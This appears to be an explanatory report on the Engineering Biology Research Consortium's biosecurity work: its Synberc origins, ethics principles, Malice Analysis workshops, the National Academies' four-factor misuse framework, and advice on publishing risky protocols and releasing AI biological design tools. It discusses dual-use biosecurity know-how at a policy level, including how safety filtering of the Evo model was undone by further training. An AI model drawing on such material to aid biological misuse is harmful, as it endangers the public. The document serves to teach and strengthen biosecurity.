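# The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's security program and its guidance for researchers

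## What EBRC is and why it treats security as part of engineering

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) is a US nonprofit partnership of academic, industrial and government members, based in Emeryville, California. It works to advance engineering biology, the design and construction of biological molecules, cells and organisms with engineering methods. This is largely the field once called synthetic biology. In *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger list fabrics, drugs and building materials among the things it can now produce. For example, researchers at EBRC's predecessor worked on a synthetic version of artemisinin, an anti-malaria drug that used to come from a plant, according to EBRC's *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)*.

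Biosafety is the prevention of accidental exposure to, or release of, biological material, as when a technician maintains the containment equipment in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. Biosecurity is the prevention of deliberate misuse of biological material, tools or knowledge, as when a company checks who a customer is before it ships synthetic DNA. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also be used to cause harm. In 2002, for example, scientists re-created poliovirus in the laboratory. The ability to rebuild a virus helps people who study the disease, but it could also help someone who wants to spread it. DiEuliis and colleagues count the poliovirus work among the findings that led to today's biosafety and biosecurity policies.

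EBRC holds that researchers should think about security while they are still designing a project. That idea is older than EBRC, and the first attempt to apply it went badly.

### The quarrel at Synberc

EBRC grew out of the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or Synberc, a group of university laboratories led from Berkeley. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded Synberc for ten years from 2006 and required it to include research on the ethical, security and social sides of its work. Synberc called this research "human practices" and made it one of its four main lines of work. According to SynBERC's *Human Practice*, Kenneth Oye of MIT ran applied work on intellectual property and on security, environmental and health risks, while the Berkeley anthropologist Paul Rabinow ran more fundamental work on ethics.

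By the summer of 2011, Rabinow had resigned. GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a repost of a *New York Times* article by Jennifer Gollan, gives the conflicting accounts. Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and preparedness, and that the center had largely ignored them. Jay Keasling, Synberc's director, said Rabinow had neither communicated his plans nor carried them out. Kevin Costa, the center's administrative director, thought the bioscientists had been waiting for Rabinow to lead while he waited for them to show enthusiasm.

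In March 2010 NSF reported that parts of the human practices group's security and risk research seemed "primarily observational" and called for a change in leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, replaced Rabinow. But Keasling's comments give Rabinow's complaint some support. Keasling called the idea of a terrorist getting customized genetic sequences from a company "kind of far-fetched", and EBRC now runs a project to find out how well DNA companies would catch a suspicious order.

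Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett later wrote a book about the experience. Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, read it as evidence of a fault in how the field is organized, including its commercial pressures and institutional demands, more than of negligence by a few scientists. Bundschuh, in a German review, noted that the social scientists had to understand the biologists' work, while nobody expected the reverse. According to Bundschuh, the book concludes that collaboration under such differences in power will almost certainly fail without fundamental change. Both reviewers relied on one party's version of events. Still, by both sides' accounts, the laboratories mostly did not adopt the security proposals, even though the funder had insisted on the research and paid for it.

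Synberc kept the line of research but dropped the word "human" from its name. Palmer and Endy (2013), in *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, described its purpose as helping to evaluate and guide best practices and policies, which is much closer to what NSF had asked for. Megan Palmer went on to co-write EBRC's commentary on ethics. EBRC's history of Synberc doesn't mention the quarrel with Rabinow, so it gives no evidence that EBRC's present approach, in which researchers examine their own projects, was a lesson learned from it.

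### Members, working group and money

Members of Synberc founded EBRC in 2016, as the NSF grant ended. Synberc had found it hard to bring in new people, so EBRC opened membership to any number of independent researchers at universities and nonprofits, and to companies and other organizations. Organizations pay annual dues, which EBRC's *Shaping the Future of Engineering Biology* (2024) lists as $1,000 for those with up to 20 employees and $30,000 for those with more than 500. A council of about 50 people, roughly 30 individual members and 20 representatives of organizations, does much of the members' work. EBRC has four focus areas, each with its own working group: research roadmapping (forecasts of what the field should try to achieve over the next two decades), education, security, and policy and international engagement.

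The Security Working Group has members from academia, industry and government. They follow new developments in the field, explain the security implications to the relevant people, and give technical advice to outside organizations that ask for it. EBRC's *Security & Engineering Biology* listed Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota as chair in November 2026, and Becky Mackelprang, EBRC's director for security programs, as staff director. The members include John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute and Laurie Zoloth, who has also worked on EBRC's ethics principles. EBRC's working groups meet online for an hour a month, so the paid staff presumably do most of the work between meetings.

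Much of the funding for EBRC's security work has come from the US government. EBRC's *Improving Security Considerations in Engineering Biology Research* credits the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with funding a broad effort to get researchers to consider the security implications of their work, through a grant whose number indicates that it dates from 2017. That effort included Malice Analysis, a workshop program that trains researchers to look for ways their own work could be misused. In February 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a two-year agreement with EBRC to develop screening and safety tools against the misuse of AI related to DNA and RNA synthesis.

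Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, supported the stress tests of DNA companies that EBRC planned for 2024 and 2025, according to EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. The State Department funds the work described in EBRC's *Strengthening Safety and Security of Biological Research Globally*, including a guidebook for people who run high-containment laboratories in Latin America and a June 2026 workshop in Buenos Aires to help write it.

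### The case for thinking about security at the design stage

EBRC wants to weave security "into the fabric of engineering biology training and research" and make it an integral part of the responsible conduct of research. Scientists already regard responsible conduct, such as reporting data honestly and giving fair credit, as part of doing their job properly, and EBRC wants them to regard security the same way.

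One reason to treat security as part of engineering is that a researcher choosing between designs is involved earlier than any regulator. DiEuliis and colleagues observe that biosafety and biosecurity policy has often reacted slowly to disruptive discoveries. Recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different sources, alarmed scientists in the early 1970s. The Asilomar conference of 1975 and the federal safety guidelines that followed it responded to a technique that already existed.

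The other reason is that governments have tended to control biology by listing dangerous organisms and toxins, which works much less well for something new than for the agents on the list. If no list covers a new construct, its designer may be the only person able to notice a problem. A 2018 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended looking for strategies that manage emerging risks better than lists of agents do, and EBRC has argued along similar lines.

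The engineering analogy suits biosafety best, however. An engineer can build containment into an organism, for instance with a "kill switch" meant to stop it surviving outside its intended setting, and then test whether the containment works. Deliberate misuse is harder to design against, because someone may misuse a method or a finding, and anyone who reads a published method can use it. Security at the design stage therefore often depends on judgment about whether to do a project, how to do it and what to release. Researchers also have to imagine a hostile user, which is a different skill from making something work, and one they may never have practiced.

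### The Statement of Ethics

EBRC's most general answer to the question of what researchers owe is its Statement of Ethics in Engineering Biology Research. In it EBRC holds that researchers must consider ethical, safety and security issues from the outset of any project design and keep doing so through deployment. Mackelprang, Aurand and colleagues (2021), in *Guiding Ethical Principles in Engineering Biology Research*, published the six principles with a commentary. They placed the statement in a tradition of scientists examining their own field, citing Asilomar and a 2015 meeting on genome editing in Napa, California. The principles, with the commentary's gloss on each, are roughly these:

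1. Seek to create products or processes that benefit people, society or the environment. Basic research qualifies, since knowledge has value in itself and may lead to benefits later.
2. Weigh the benefits of research against potential harms. Researchers should consult published standards in their area, stay within the law and keep up contact with experts in bioethics and other disciplines.
3. Bring equity and justice into education, research, policy and commercialization. This means asking which groups may or may not benefit from an innovation, and consulting them.
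4. Seek to distribute the results of early-stage research openly. The commentary thinks academics already do this well and encourages companies to share more.
5. Protect people's rights, including researchers' freedom of inquiry and the free and informed consent of research participants.
6. Support open communication with those whom the work might affect. Some applications, such as gene drives (which push a genetic change through a wild population), could affect whole ecosystems, and people living there have at least a right to accurate and timely information.

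None of the six mentions deliberate misuse by name, but the paragraph after them obliges scientists and engineers to be aware of possible misuses of their research and to communicate them. It also calls for safeguards against outcomes that include the development of biological or chemical weapons. The statement doesn't specify whom to tell about possible misuses. The choice matters because a warning in a journal could also give readers the idea, a risk that is much smaller in a confidential conversation with a funder or a biosafety officer.

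The fourth principle raises a similar problem when an early result turns out to be both useful and dangerous. Openness favors publishing it, while the second principle and the duty to provide safeguards favor withholding some of it, and the statement doesn't rank them. "Seek to" leaves some room for exceptions, and one can reasonably read the safeguards as a limit on openness, but Mackelprang and colleagues don't state such an exception where they discuss the fourth principle. A researcher with a hard case needs more specific guidance about publication, and EBRC has since worked on some.

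The statement requires researchers to follow the principles "to remain in good-standing in the community", but doesn't specify who decides that someone has lost good standing or what happens next. Under its membership rules, EBRC expects applicants for individual membership to be in good standing, with no ethical or biosafety concerns, misconduct or similar issues against them. The rules describe no procedure for removing a member later. For companies, the 2024 brochure's criteria don't mention good standing; they are a connection to biotechnology, an interest in taking part and payment of dues. The principles may well influence people who care what their colleagues think, but they give EBRC very little power to act against people who don't.

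### The 2022 proposal for a government initiative

EBRC has also asked the government for things that a voluntary code can't provide. In September 2022 President Biden signed an executive order on biotechnology that directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to launch a Biosafety and Biosecurity Innovation Initiative. That December, EBRC published *A Biosafety & Biosecurity Innovation Initiative* (2022), a policy paper that proposed what the initiative should include.

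EBRC wanted a working group across federal agencies, with full-time staff, to do three jobs: keep assessing the vulnerabilities of the biotechnology economy, coordinate research funding, and give people reasons to adopt good practice. The research it suggested funding included:

- kill switches and other forms of biological containment
- better DNA synthesis screening, meaning the checks on what customers order and who they are
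- machine learning tools that predict what an engineered sequence or organism will do
- studies of which safety and security practices laboratories and manufacturers now use, and with what results
- social science on why people do or don't adopt new practices

Some of the money would have gone to projects that pair social scientists with technical researchers, some of them led by the social scientists. The suggestion is notable after Synberc because it would have given social scientists their own budget.

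EBRC also proposed a reporting system modeled on aviation's, in which companies would report incidents and near-misses in confidence to an independent third party. The third party would help them fix the problem, look for patterns across reports and share the lessons. EBRC added that this should not replace any reporting that the law already requires. It also wanted funders to score grant proposals partly on their attention to safety and security, but warned against a "compliance culture" of boilerplate answers. That worry seems right, because applicants will learn to write a paragraph on security if it earns points.

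HHS and DHS got as far as publishing a plan, the *Biosafety and Biosecurity Innovation Initiative Plan for the Bioeconomy* (2024), in December 2024. Three months later, on March 14, 2025, President Trump rescinded the 2022 executive order behind the initiative (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *President Trump Revokes 2022 EO on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing*).

### Can a field's promoter also guard it?

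One objection to EBRC's security program is that an organization that exists to promote a field is poorly placed to police it. EBRC promotes the field openly. Its brochure invites companies to help "direct the future of the field", and it charges its working groups with identifying and promoting research opportunities. Companies pay dues and hold seats on the council. EBRC lists James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, on both its board and its steering committee. None of this implies bad faith, and a security program without industry participants would have much less knowledge of how industry works. But people whose careers and revenue depend on a technology have reasons to find its risks manageable.

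Mackelprang and colleagues offer EBRC's statement as a supplement to policy and regulation, not a replacement, and the statement supports "appropriate public and State oversight and review". This is more modest than Keasling's 2011 claim that synthetic biologists diligently police themselves. It is also accurate, since EBRC doesn't license or inspect anyone.

The reply is only as good as the rules being supplemented, and those rules are changing in the United States. A federal policy dated July 20, 2026 replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research, and Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* describes its main instrument as a bar on federal support for the riskiest work. Such a bar has little effect on a company that takes no federal money, so a voluntary code matters more there.

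EBRC also helps shape the rules. The ethics commentary expresses the hope that researchers who take part in governance will keep officials informed and so spare the field undue regulation. Officials need people who understand the science, but they risk hearing about the hazards mainly from those who would bear the burden of controlling them.

In its stress tests of DNA companies, EBRC set out to look for weaknesses in an industry that has a seat on its board. It planned from the start to publish the results without naming the companies. That probably makes the companies more willing to cooperate, but it also keeps customers who read the report from knowing which ones to avoid.

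## How researchers learn to assess their own projects for misuse

EBRC's Malice Analysis workshop is meant to give researchers practice at imagining a hostile user. They examine their own projects for ways somebody could misuse them, then look for ways to make misuse harder.

EBRC's *Malice Analysis* describes two versions of the workshop, an academic one for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and another for people in industry. Companies tend to think of security as protecting their intellectual property and physical materials. In the industry workshop, EBRC asks them to consider how someone might misuse the technology itself, which locking up materials does not prevent once a product is on sale.

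### How a session runs

The academic workshop takes about four hours. The program in EBRC's *Malice Analysis, University of Washington* consists of talks and discussion for everyone, analysis of participants' projects in small groups, and a debrief over lunch. People who complete the full program get a certificate they can list on a CV. *Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource*, a set of teaching materials by Olsen and Lee (2025), gives a sample plan in which the talks introduce the field, a framework for judging projects and a case study before the groups begin.

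EBRC held one of these workshops at the University of Texas at Austin on June 19, 2019. Lakhani (2019), in *The Biosecurity Battle*, reported that Clem Fortman and Douglas Friedman led the workshop for about 35 graduate students and postdocs. The first hour covered why the issue matters. Small groups then used a rubric to identify possible misuses of their members' own research, working from abstracts, and to suggest ways to prevent them. After lunch, a leader from each group presented its ideas to everyone and answered questions.

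One group worked on a project whose researchers studied harmful molecules in air pollution to protect people from them. The group discussed how likely a hostile person was to obtain the information, what expertise and equipment that person would need, and what anyone could do if something went wrong.

Kasia Dinkeloo, a plant scientist who attended, had rarely thought of her research as anything but positive. She found the workshop useful, but was confident that the expertise, resources and environment needed for most of the projects would rule out misuse. She may well be right, but newcomers to the subject made that judgment within a few hours, and it depends on barriers that tend to fall as tools get easier to use.

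The workshops moved online during the pandemic, and EBRC offered several in September 2020 (*Malice Analysis*, 2020). *Malice Analysis at Rice University* (2021) advertised a three-and-a-half-hour session open to anyone in engineering biology. Rice faculty hosted it partly to build a security community in Houston. EBRC (2021) announced another at Northwestern University that November. On its program page, EBRC still invites institutions and companies to host a workshop but lists no dates.

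EBRC promises in its notices to teach participants what to do if they find a problem and don't know how to proceed, but the notices don't give the steps. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) recommend that scientists contact someone better informed at their institution, and that training programs make sure they know whom to call and feel safe doing so. A participant with a serious concern should probably go to the project's leader and the biosafety staff before describing it to anyone else. The groups in Austin presented to the whole room, which suits an exercise better than a real hazard.

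### The four factors

The framework comes from the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), which a committee of 13 experts wrote for the Department of Defense. The committee wanted a consistent way to judge how much concern a new biological capability deserves, and it settled on four factors, each with several questions.

| Factor | Questions | Concern is higher when |
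|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How easy is it to use? How fast is it developing? What barriers remain? Do other technologies make it more powerful? | Many people could use it and few barriers remain |
| Usability as a weapon | Could someone produce and deliver it? How many people could it harm, and how badly? How predictable are the results? | The harm would be wide or severe and the result reliable |
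| Requirements of actors | What expertise would they need? What money, equipment and other resources? How large an organization? | A person or small group could manage with little |
| Potential for mitigation | Could anyone deter or prevent an attack, recognize it, trace it to those responsible, and limit the damage? | Existing defenses would work badly |

The committee rated each factor on a relative scale from low to high, then compared capabilities and made an overall judgment. It didn't assign weights or calculate a score, because the factors overlap. For example, a technology that is easy to use also requires less expertise.

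Another common approach, red-teaming, is to write detailed attack scenarios and look for weaknesses. The National Academies thought this could be informative, but noted that people can invent an almost limitless number of malicious schemes, so the work is never complete. Malice Analysis combines the two approaches by having participants invent misuses of a project, then use the factors to help decide which ones deserve attention.

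The framework suits defense planners better than it suits a student with one project. The committee assessed 11 capabilities side by side, and a rating of "medium" means little without other ratings to compare it to. A small group with several projects can make some comparisons. The committee also had specialists in public health and risk assessment alongside its biologists. A graduate student may know how hard a technique is but have little idea how quickly a health department would notice an outbreak.

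The framework does not cover how likely an attack is, because the National Academies did not use intelligence about who might want to attack. They also did not weigh benefits against risks. They limited the study to threats to human health and military personnel, leaving out attacks on crops and livestock. They thought the framework might be useful there too, but a plant scientist like Dinkeloo would have to adapt it.

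### A worked example

One of Olsen and Lee's fictional cases concerns Ariana, a postdoc who studies how two proteins on the surface of flu viruses affect infection and spread. She uses her data to train an AI model that predicts which subtypes the annual vaccine should cover, and its predictions have been good so far. The model has also identified several uncommon subtypes that could cause worse epidemics than past ones if they became common. Ariana and the head of her laboratory worry that publishing the model and data would help someone design a more harmful virus.

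Olsen and Lee ask whether the work is dual-use, whether a model's developer is at fault if someone else misuses it, and what the reader would do in Ariana's place. They don't answer these questions. A group that applied the four factors might reason as follows.

A published model is easy to copy and run, and AI tools for biology are improving fast, so the technology is fairly usable. The main barrier is getting from a prediction about a virus to an actual virus. The group should ask how hard that step is and whether other tools are making it easier.

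Flu can infect a large number of people, which raises the rating for usability as a weapon, but the uncertainty of the results lowers it. There is some reason to trust Ariana's model on the subtypes that vaccines normally cover, but that is weak evidence that it is right about rare ones.

An attacker would still need trained people and a suitable laboratory, which lowers the concern. The model might save them some research into what to look for, but this would matter more to a well-funded program than to an amateur.

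As for mitigation, health agencies already watch for unusual flu, and manufacturers update the vaccine regularly. Ariana's model could help them choose what to put in it. But a vaccine against an unexpected subtype would take time to make and distribute, and officials might not know at first whether an outbreak was natural.

A moderate level of concern seems reasonable. Most of it comes from the release of the model and the predictions about rare subtypes, and much less from using the model privately to advise vaccine makers. The group should revise its view if the facts change. A version that anyone could use through a simple website would be more worrying, while a vaccine that worked against most flu subtypes would make the whole project less worrying. Ariana can't decide whether to publish from the ratings alone, because the framework leaves out the benefits of publishing.

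### The teaching resource

Meagan Olsen and Ying-Chiang Jeffrey Lee wrote the resource as members of EBRC's Student and Postdoc Association. It contains four short cases and two long ones, with discussion questions, a glossary and a reading list. Besides Ariana's, the short cases are about:

- a team that wants to plant engineered trees to capture carbon, and may spray them with an engineered virus
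- a fertility researcher whose senior colleague, a member of her tenure committee, wants her help with editing human eggs
- a scientist whose promising drug came from Indigenous knowledge, and a company that won't honor the agreement to share the benefits

These three mostly concern ethics and environmental safety, while both long cases deal directly with misuse. In one, a graduate student accidentally makes a fictional virus more lethal. Her professor stops the tests, tells her to keep quiet, and consults biosafety experts and the company that funds the work. Another student finds the data and suspects a conspiracy. The professor's caution is defensible, but he has left his other students unable to distinguish it from a cover-up.

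The other long case follows Professor Ramir, whose laboratory has released an AI tool for designing proteins. A user from a country with a suspected weapons program emails for help after triggering two of the tool's warnings. He says he is developing something to break down a neurotoxin, which may be true, and the warnings are sometimes false alarms. Olsen and Lee ask whether a researcher's country of origin should bring extra scrutiny, and whether the reader would know whom to contact. The case gives readers practice in judging a person's intentions, which the Academies' framework leaves out.

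The lesson plans fit three settings:

- In a class period, students spend 10 minutes reading a short case, 30 to 35 minutes on its questions, and 5 to 10 minutes on what researchers could do differently. A high-school version leaves time to connect the case with earlier lessons.
- A journal club spends 15 minutes on an introductory article about biosafety and biosecurity, 30 minutes on a case, and 10 to 15 minutes on the members' own projects.
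- A workshop begins with 5 to 10 minutes of definitions and 10 minutes of first reactions. Groups then spend 40 to 50 minutes on the questions for their case, mix with people who had other cases, and finish with 10 to 20 minutes all together.

Olsen and Lee tell facilitators not to cut off a good conversation to get through every question. As follow-up work, they suggest that graduate students apply the four factors to their own research, in a short paper or a talk to classmates. According to EBRC's *Curriculum Module*, the cases should stimulate discussion and are "not intended to create experts".

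For students who want to go further, Olsen and Lee had earlier helped develop the BIoSecurity Opportunities Nexus (BISON), which EBRC was offering by October 2023. EBRC's *Suggest an Opportunity (BISON)* describes it as a list of degree programs, scholarships, fellowships and internships in the United States and abroad. The World Health Organization also has new training tools on overseeing dual-use research, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter.

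### Evidence on the training

EBRC's public descriptions of Malice Analysis give no total number of participants and no survey of what they knew or did before and after. Lakhani's article gives an attendance figure for one session and includes favorable remarks from one person who was there, Dinkeloo. It appeared on the website of the Ellington laboratory at the host university, so it is hardly an independent evaluation. Without a follow-up, such as asking participants six months later whether they have changed a project, held something back or consulted anyone, it is hard to know whether the workshop changes behavior.

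There is better evidence that researchers need some kind of training. In early 2022, Greene and colleagues surveyed 127 researchers at one prestigious US university, all of whom worked in laboratories that manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Of these, 70% had received training on laboratory accidents, but only 13% had received any on deliberate misuse and 7% on the release of information that others could misuse.

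The survey also asked how often a typical scientist in the respondent's field should consider each risk, and how often the respondent did. Only 1 of 24 students, postdocs and staff, and 1 of 7 faculty members, considered deliberate misuse as often as they said a typical scientist should. Yet 82% agreed at least slightly that considering it was unofficially their responsibility.

Incentives are probably part of the reason. Only seven respondents thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks, and most thought the pressures discouraged it. A workshop that teaches people what to look for can't do much about what gets them hired. EBRC's certificate is a small step toward changing those incentives.

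One result supports EBRC's case for starting early. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the burden of dealing with information risks at 2.39 during project design, 2.64 during data collection and 3.29 during writing and publication. These ratings are opinions, not measured effort, but they fit the common-sense view that a project is easier to change before anyone has done the work.

The survey has clear limits. Each of the three main sets of questions went to fewer than 40 people, and most respondents worked with relatively low-risk organisms. Palmer co-wrote both the survey and EBRC's commentary on ethics. Still, Greene and colleagues are probably right that the people who ignored the invitation care less about these risks than those who answered. In Switzerland, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) similarly found that awareness was greatest among some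 synthetic biologists and people who worked with dangerous agents, and low in most other fields. Graduate students there said their university education had not covered misuse.

None of this directly tests how well researchers know the dual-use rules, but there are signs that they struggle with them. When Greene and colleagues asked 17 respondents about the kinds of harm in the government's definition of dual-use research of concern, most had considered harm to the public, and far fewer had considered harm to crops, livestock or materials. Specialists struggle too. For *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in October 2024 to discuss that year's federal policy, since withdrawn. Participants found it so vague that, as one put it, people "literally don't know how to apply this".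 This is a reason to teach judgment as well as rules, since the four factors remain usable when the policy changes.

The largest weakness of EBRC's training is that it is mostly voluntary. Olsen and Lee know of no required biosecurity class for general life-science students, undergraduate or graduate. Volunteers are likely to be people who already care about biosecurity, although Dinkeloo's remarks suggest that a campus workshop can also reach someone who had barely considered it.

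Compulsory training would reach more people, as it has for biosafety. But Olsen and Lee observe that some trainees do only the minimum that biosafety rules require, and the same could happen with security training. It would probably be better to add a case discussion to the courses on responsible research that many students already have to take. The class-period lesson takes less than an hour, though EBRC hasn't said how many courses have used it.

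Greene and colleagues suggest a quick check of every project, using a tool such as the Dual-Use Quickscan, a checklist from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. Most projects would pass easily, so researchers could spend their time on the few that didn't. People who would never sign up for a workshop might still use a checklist, though it is a poor substitute for four hours of discussion.

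## Deciding what to publish, what to release and what needs outside review

Ariana still has to decide what to do with her flu model, and EBRC's ethics principles don't rank openness against safeguards. EBRC and its members have given more specific advice about publishing papers, releasing AI tools and sending projects to the government for review.

### Publishing a paper

In early 2021, a journal of laboratory methods published step-by-step instructions for building SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Research papers had already described this kind of work, but only briefly, while a protocol has enough detail for people new to a technique to carry it out. In *Making Security Viral*, EBRC members Mackelprang, Adamala and colleagues argued that the instructions put the virus within reach of people with little training, no suitable laboratory or bad intentions. At the time, only the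 highest-risk groups in the United States could get vaccines, and much of the world had no access to them.

They made three recommendations:

1. Journals should require a safety and security review of any protocol for building certain dangerous viruses from scratch. These are human, animal or plant viruses that are likely to spread easily and cause severe disease or many deaths.
2. If a journal publishes such a protocol, the paper itself should describe the review, the risks and the precautions that users should take.
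3. Journals, researchers and funders should develop a basic security check for engineering biology papers in general.

For the protocols, the group wanted three to five reviewers qualified to judge security, because experts often disagree about biological threats and the group didn't want one or two people to make a decision that could affect the whole world. The reviewers would ask what the protocol adds to published methods, whether an effective vaccine is available worldwide, and whether regulations restrict the materials. Usually they would ask for changes, such as clearer warnings about the laboratory conditions the work requires. Occasionally they might advise the journal to reject the paper or delay it until vaccines or treatments were easier to get.

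Turning down a protocol for publication is a fairly small restriction on open science. Experts could still read the earlier papers and write to the scientists who did the work. The restriction would most affect people who need every step explained, which is its purpose when the protocol involves a dangerous virus.

The third recommendation would affect many more researchers. Mackelprang and colleagues suggested that journals ask every author in the field:

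1. Did you identify any security concerns about this work?
2. What security evaluation did your institution, your funder or a government-supported board carry out?
3. Can you summarize whether publication poses a substantial risk?
4. What steps to reduce the risk did you consider?
5. Has another journal rejected the work because of security concerns?
6. Will you restrict access to the materials needed to reproduce the research, and how?

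They wanted journals to publish the answers, as they do with statements on ethics and safety, so that people could see and debate where the limits on publication are. They also expected published statements to give authors a reason to take precautions, since they would have to describe them, to show readers that a security evaluation is a normal part of research, and to provide evidence for improving later reviews. They conceded that a statement might attract people who want to cause harm, but thought it could also alert the authorities.

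Publishing all the answers seems unwise. Naming the committee that reviewed a project does no harm, but readers could learn from a frank answer to the third question how the work could be used as a weapon. Authors could give the editor a full answer and publish a shorter one.

Authors also have reasons not to be frank, since admitting a concern can delay a paper or get it rejected. The fifth question is meant to catch people who take a rejected paper from journal to journal, but it relies on their honesty unless journals share information with each other. And an author can post a paper as a preprint before any journal has reviewed it.

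Protocols for building dangerous viruses are rare, so journals could manage to find a few extra reviewers for each. A questionnaire for every paper would be more work, and few editors or reviewers know much about security. Mackelprang and colleagues therefore wanted the questions for editors and reviewers to be light, and proposed a pilot at one or more journals. Journals could also form a consortium to agree on standards, as DNA companies have done.

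*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) supports a weaker version of this. It asks journals to consider setting up reviews for the riskiest papers, but doesn't specify how many reviewers to use or what they should ask. If a journal tells authors to identify such work in their cover letters, which readers generally don't see, the policy also expects them to describe their precautions.

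### Releasing an AI tool

A biological design tool is an AI model that predicts or designs biological sequences, structures or functions. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and RFDiffusion designs new proteins. Developers often release a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then copy the model, modify it and run it privately, and the developer can't take it back.

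EBRC at first doubted that anyone could restrict these tools, but has since moved toward advising review of a small number of them. Its advice began with *Security Considerations at the Intersection of Engineering Biology and Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2023 white paper on three areas of concern.

EBRC worried that AI would reduce the rounds of trial and error in biological design. An employee misusing a laboratory might then spend less time there and be less likely to raise suspicion. But EBRC thought no one could effectively restrict the development of design tools, because people around the world build and share them openly. It preferred to strengthen the checks on physical materials such as DNA, and to train researchers to notice unusual work around them. It also suggested that developers could require users to log in and could record their queries, which might help investigators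 later.

An autonomous laboratory uses AI and robots to plan an experiment, run it and use the results to plan the next one. An insider, a dishonest customer or a hacker might misuse such a laboratory. EBRC suggested requiring a person, or in some cases more than one, to approve each round before the robots build anything. It knew of no security standards for laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, and wanted the government to fund work on developing them.

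EBRC's members disagreed about large language models such as ChatGPT. The models might help a person with some training to use a design tool or fix a failed experiment. But EBRC doubted that written answers could replace laboratory skill, and pointed out that a malicious user might waste time on a model's mistakes. The second point weakens as models make fewer mistakes. EBRC's main recommendation was a standing international forum to identify such risks and develop good practice.

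EBRC gave more specific advice in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), its December response to the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST. EBRC recommended defining capability thresholds, meaning abilities that would make a model risky enough to need extra precautions. A panel of AI researchers and biosecurity experts would review proposals for publicly funded models that might cross a threshold. The panel could recommend safety features, testing or limits on access.

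EBRC wanted tests to measure "uplift", or how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. It also wanted tests of several tools used together, since each might seem safe on its own. EBRC acknowledged that a detailed test for dangerous abilities can show people how to find and use them, so it proposed restricting access to the test materials and detailed results.

In September 2025, EBRC published a longer assessment, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*. Rivera and Mackelprang (2025) judged four kinds of measure by how much they would reduce risk and how much they would hinder useful research.

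**Controlling access to models.** Under managed access, a developer decides who can use a tool and how, usually by running it on its own servers. This lets the developer monitor what users do and keep the weights private, but outside researchers can't adapt the model to their own data and may be unable to check it properly. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, scientists complained that even the peer reviewers hadn't been given access to the code. Most academic groups can't afford the servers, and they have no particular skill at judging which users to trust. Rivera concluded that managed access wasn't the most appropriate control for current tools. He wanted federal agencies to first work out which capabilities are dangerous, and the Department of Energy's laboratories to expand the computing facilities that could later host riskier models.

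Rivera supported tiered limits on access to a few sensitive datasets. His model was All of Us, a National Institutes of Health program that links people's genomes to their medical histories. Before a user can access its more detailed data, the user's institution must accept responsibility, and the user must complete training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct. Users do this once, not for every project.

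Rivera was less impressed by filtering, in which developers leave hazardous data out of a model's training. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Soon after its release, other researchers trained it further on such viruses. Filtering therefore works only if the developer also controls the weights, and he advised against relying on it as the main safeguard.

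**Setting thresholds.** President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data if the training used more than 10^23 operations. AlphaFold 3 used 1.38 × 10^23, just above the threshold. RFDiffusion used 2.14 × 10^20, hundreds of times less, although designing new proteins may well be the riskier ability. Rivera concluded that computation was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on capability would be better, but few tests exist for the dangerous capabilities of biological design tools.

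Rivera strongly favored better screening of orders by the companies that make DNA, since a design can't hurt anyone until somebody builds it. But screening is one of the last chances to stop a harmful project, and he didn't want it to be the only one.

Some protein designers had argued at a January 2025 workshop that designs are not hazards in themselves, partly because researchers must test many to find one that works. Rivera replied that better tools would reduce the number of tests, and that it is safer to catch a threat at the design stage. This is a good reply, but it weakens his case for delaying managed access, because a developer who waits to see whether a tool is dangerous before restricting it may already have released the weights.

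The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was keener to start. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) proposed a managed access platform for biological design tools. A shared platform would spare each laboratory the expense of building its own, which answers one of Rivera's main objections. Since he also wanted public facilities that could host risky models, the disagreement is largely about timing. EBRC has kept working on the question. In May 2026, Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* proposed a managed access framework for biotechnology.

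Someone in Ariana's position should test a model before releasing its weights. If she is unsure about the results, she can let a few vaccine researchers use it on her own computers and release more later.

### Submitting research to government review

Dual-use research of concern was the US government's term for dual-use research that needed special oversight. EBRC's *Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight of Dual Use Research* (2023) explains that the older rules had two tests. Researchers had to identify any work with one of 15 listed agents or toxins, and their institution then considered whether the work could have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful. A separate policy covered funding for work that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The government combined the two policies in 2024.

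In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially "dangerous gain-of-function" research and ordered a new policy. Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent or toxin in ways that make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Scientists do it to anticipate how viruses may evolve and to prepare vaccines. (The order also dealt with DNA synthesis screening.)

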